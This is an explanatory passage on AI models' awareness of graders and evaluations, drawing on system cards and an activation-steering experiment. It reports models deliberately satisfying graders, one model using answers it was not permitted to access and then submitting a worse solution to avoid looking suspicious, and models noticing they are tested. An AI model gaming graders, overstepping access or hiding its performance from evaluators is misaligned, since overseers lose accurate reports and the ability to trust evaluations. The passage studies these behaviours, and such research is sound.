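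Awareness of the grader seems to be more common where graders are easier to exploit. Digital Applied (2026), a website that analysed the June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, reports it in about 24% of training episodes in coding environments with a high risk of exploitation. In about 6%, the awareness was "exploitative", meaning that the model appeared to be deliberately trying to satisfy the grader. In most cases, the model seemed to expect a grader without changing its behaviour to suit it. The 24% and the 5% for Opus 4.8 cover different sets of tasks, so they don't show that awareness rose from one model to the next.

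A model can also hide an advantage it has gained. Anthropic's April card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a case in which the model gained access to the correct answers without permission. It then deliberately submitted a worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". To do this, the model had to predict how an evaluator would react, which copying answers out of habit would not require.

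Awareness of being tested is different from awareness of a grader. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being in an evaluation significantly more often than earlier models did, with only modest effects on its behaviour so far. Anthropic has since released newer models, including Claude Fable 5.1 in September 2026, and their rates may differ.

Anthropic tested whether grader awareness affected Claude Fable 5's behaviour by adjusting the model's activations to suppress its internal representation of a grader during training tasks. The model's reward fell, so some of that reward had depended on the representation. This comes closer than the o3 experiments to measuring what a model gains from representing its grader. But the changes in behaviour were mostly superficial. The model used fewer of the habits of style and presentation that graders had encouraged, and Anthropic saw no large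 change in how often it misbehaved.
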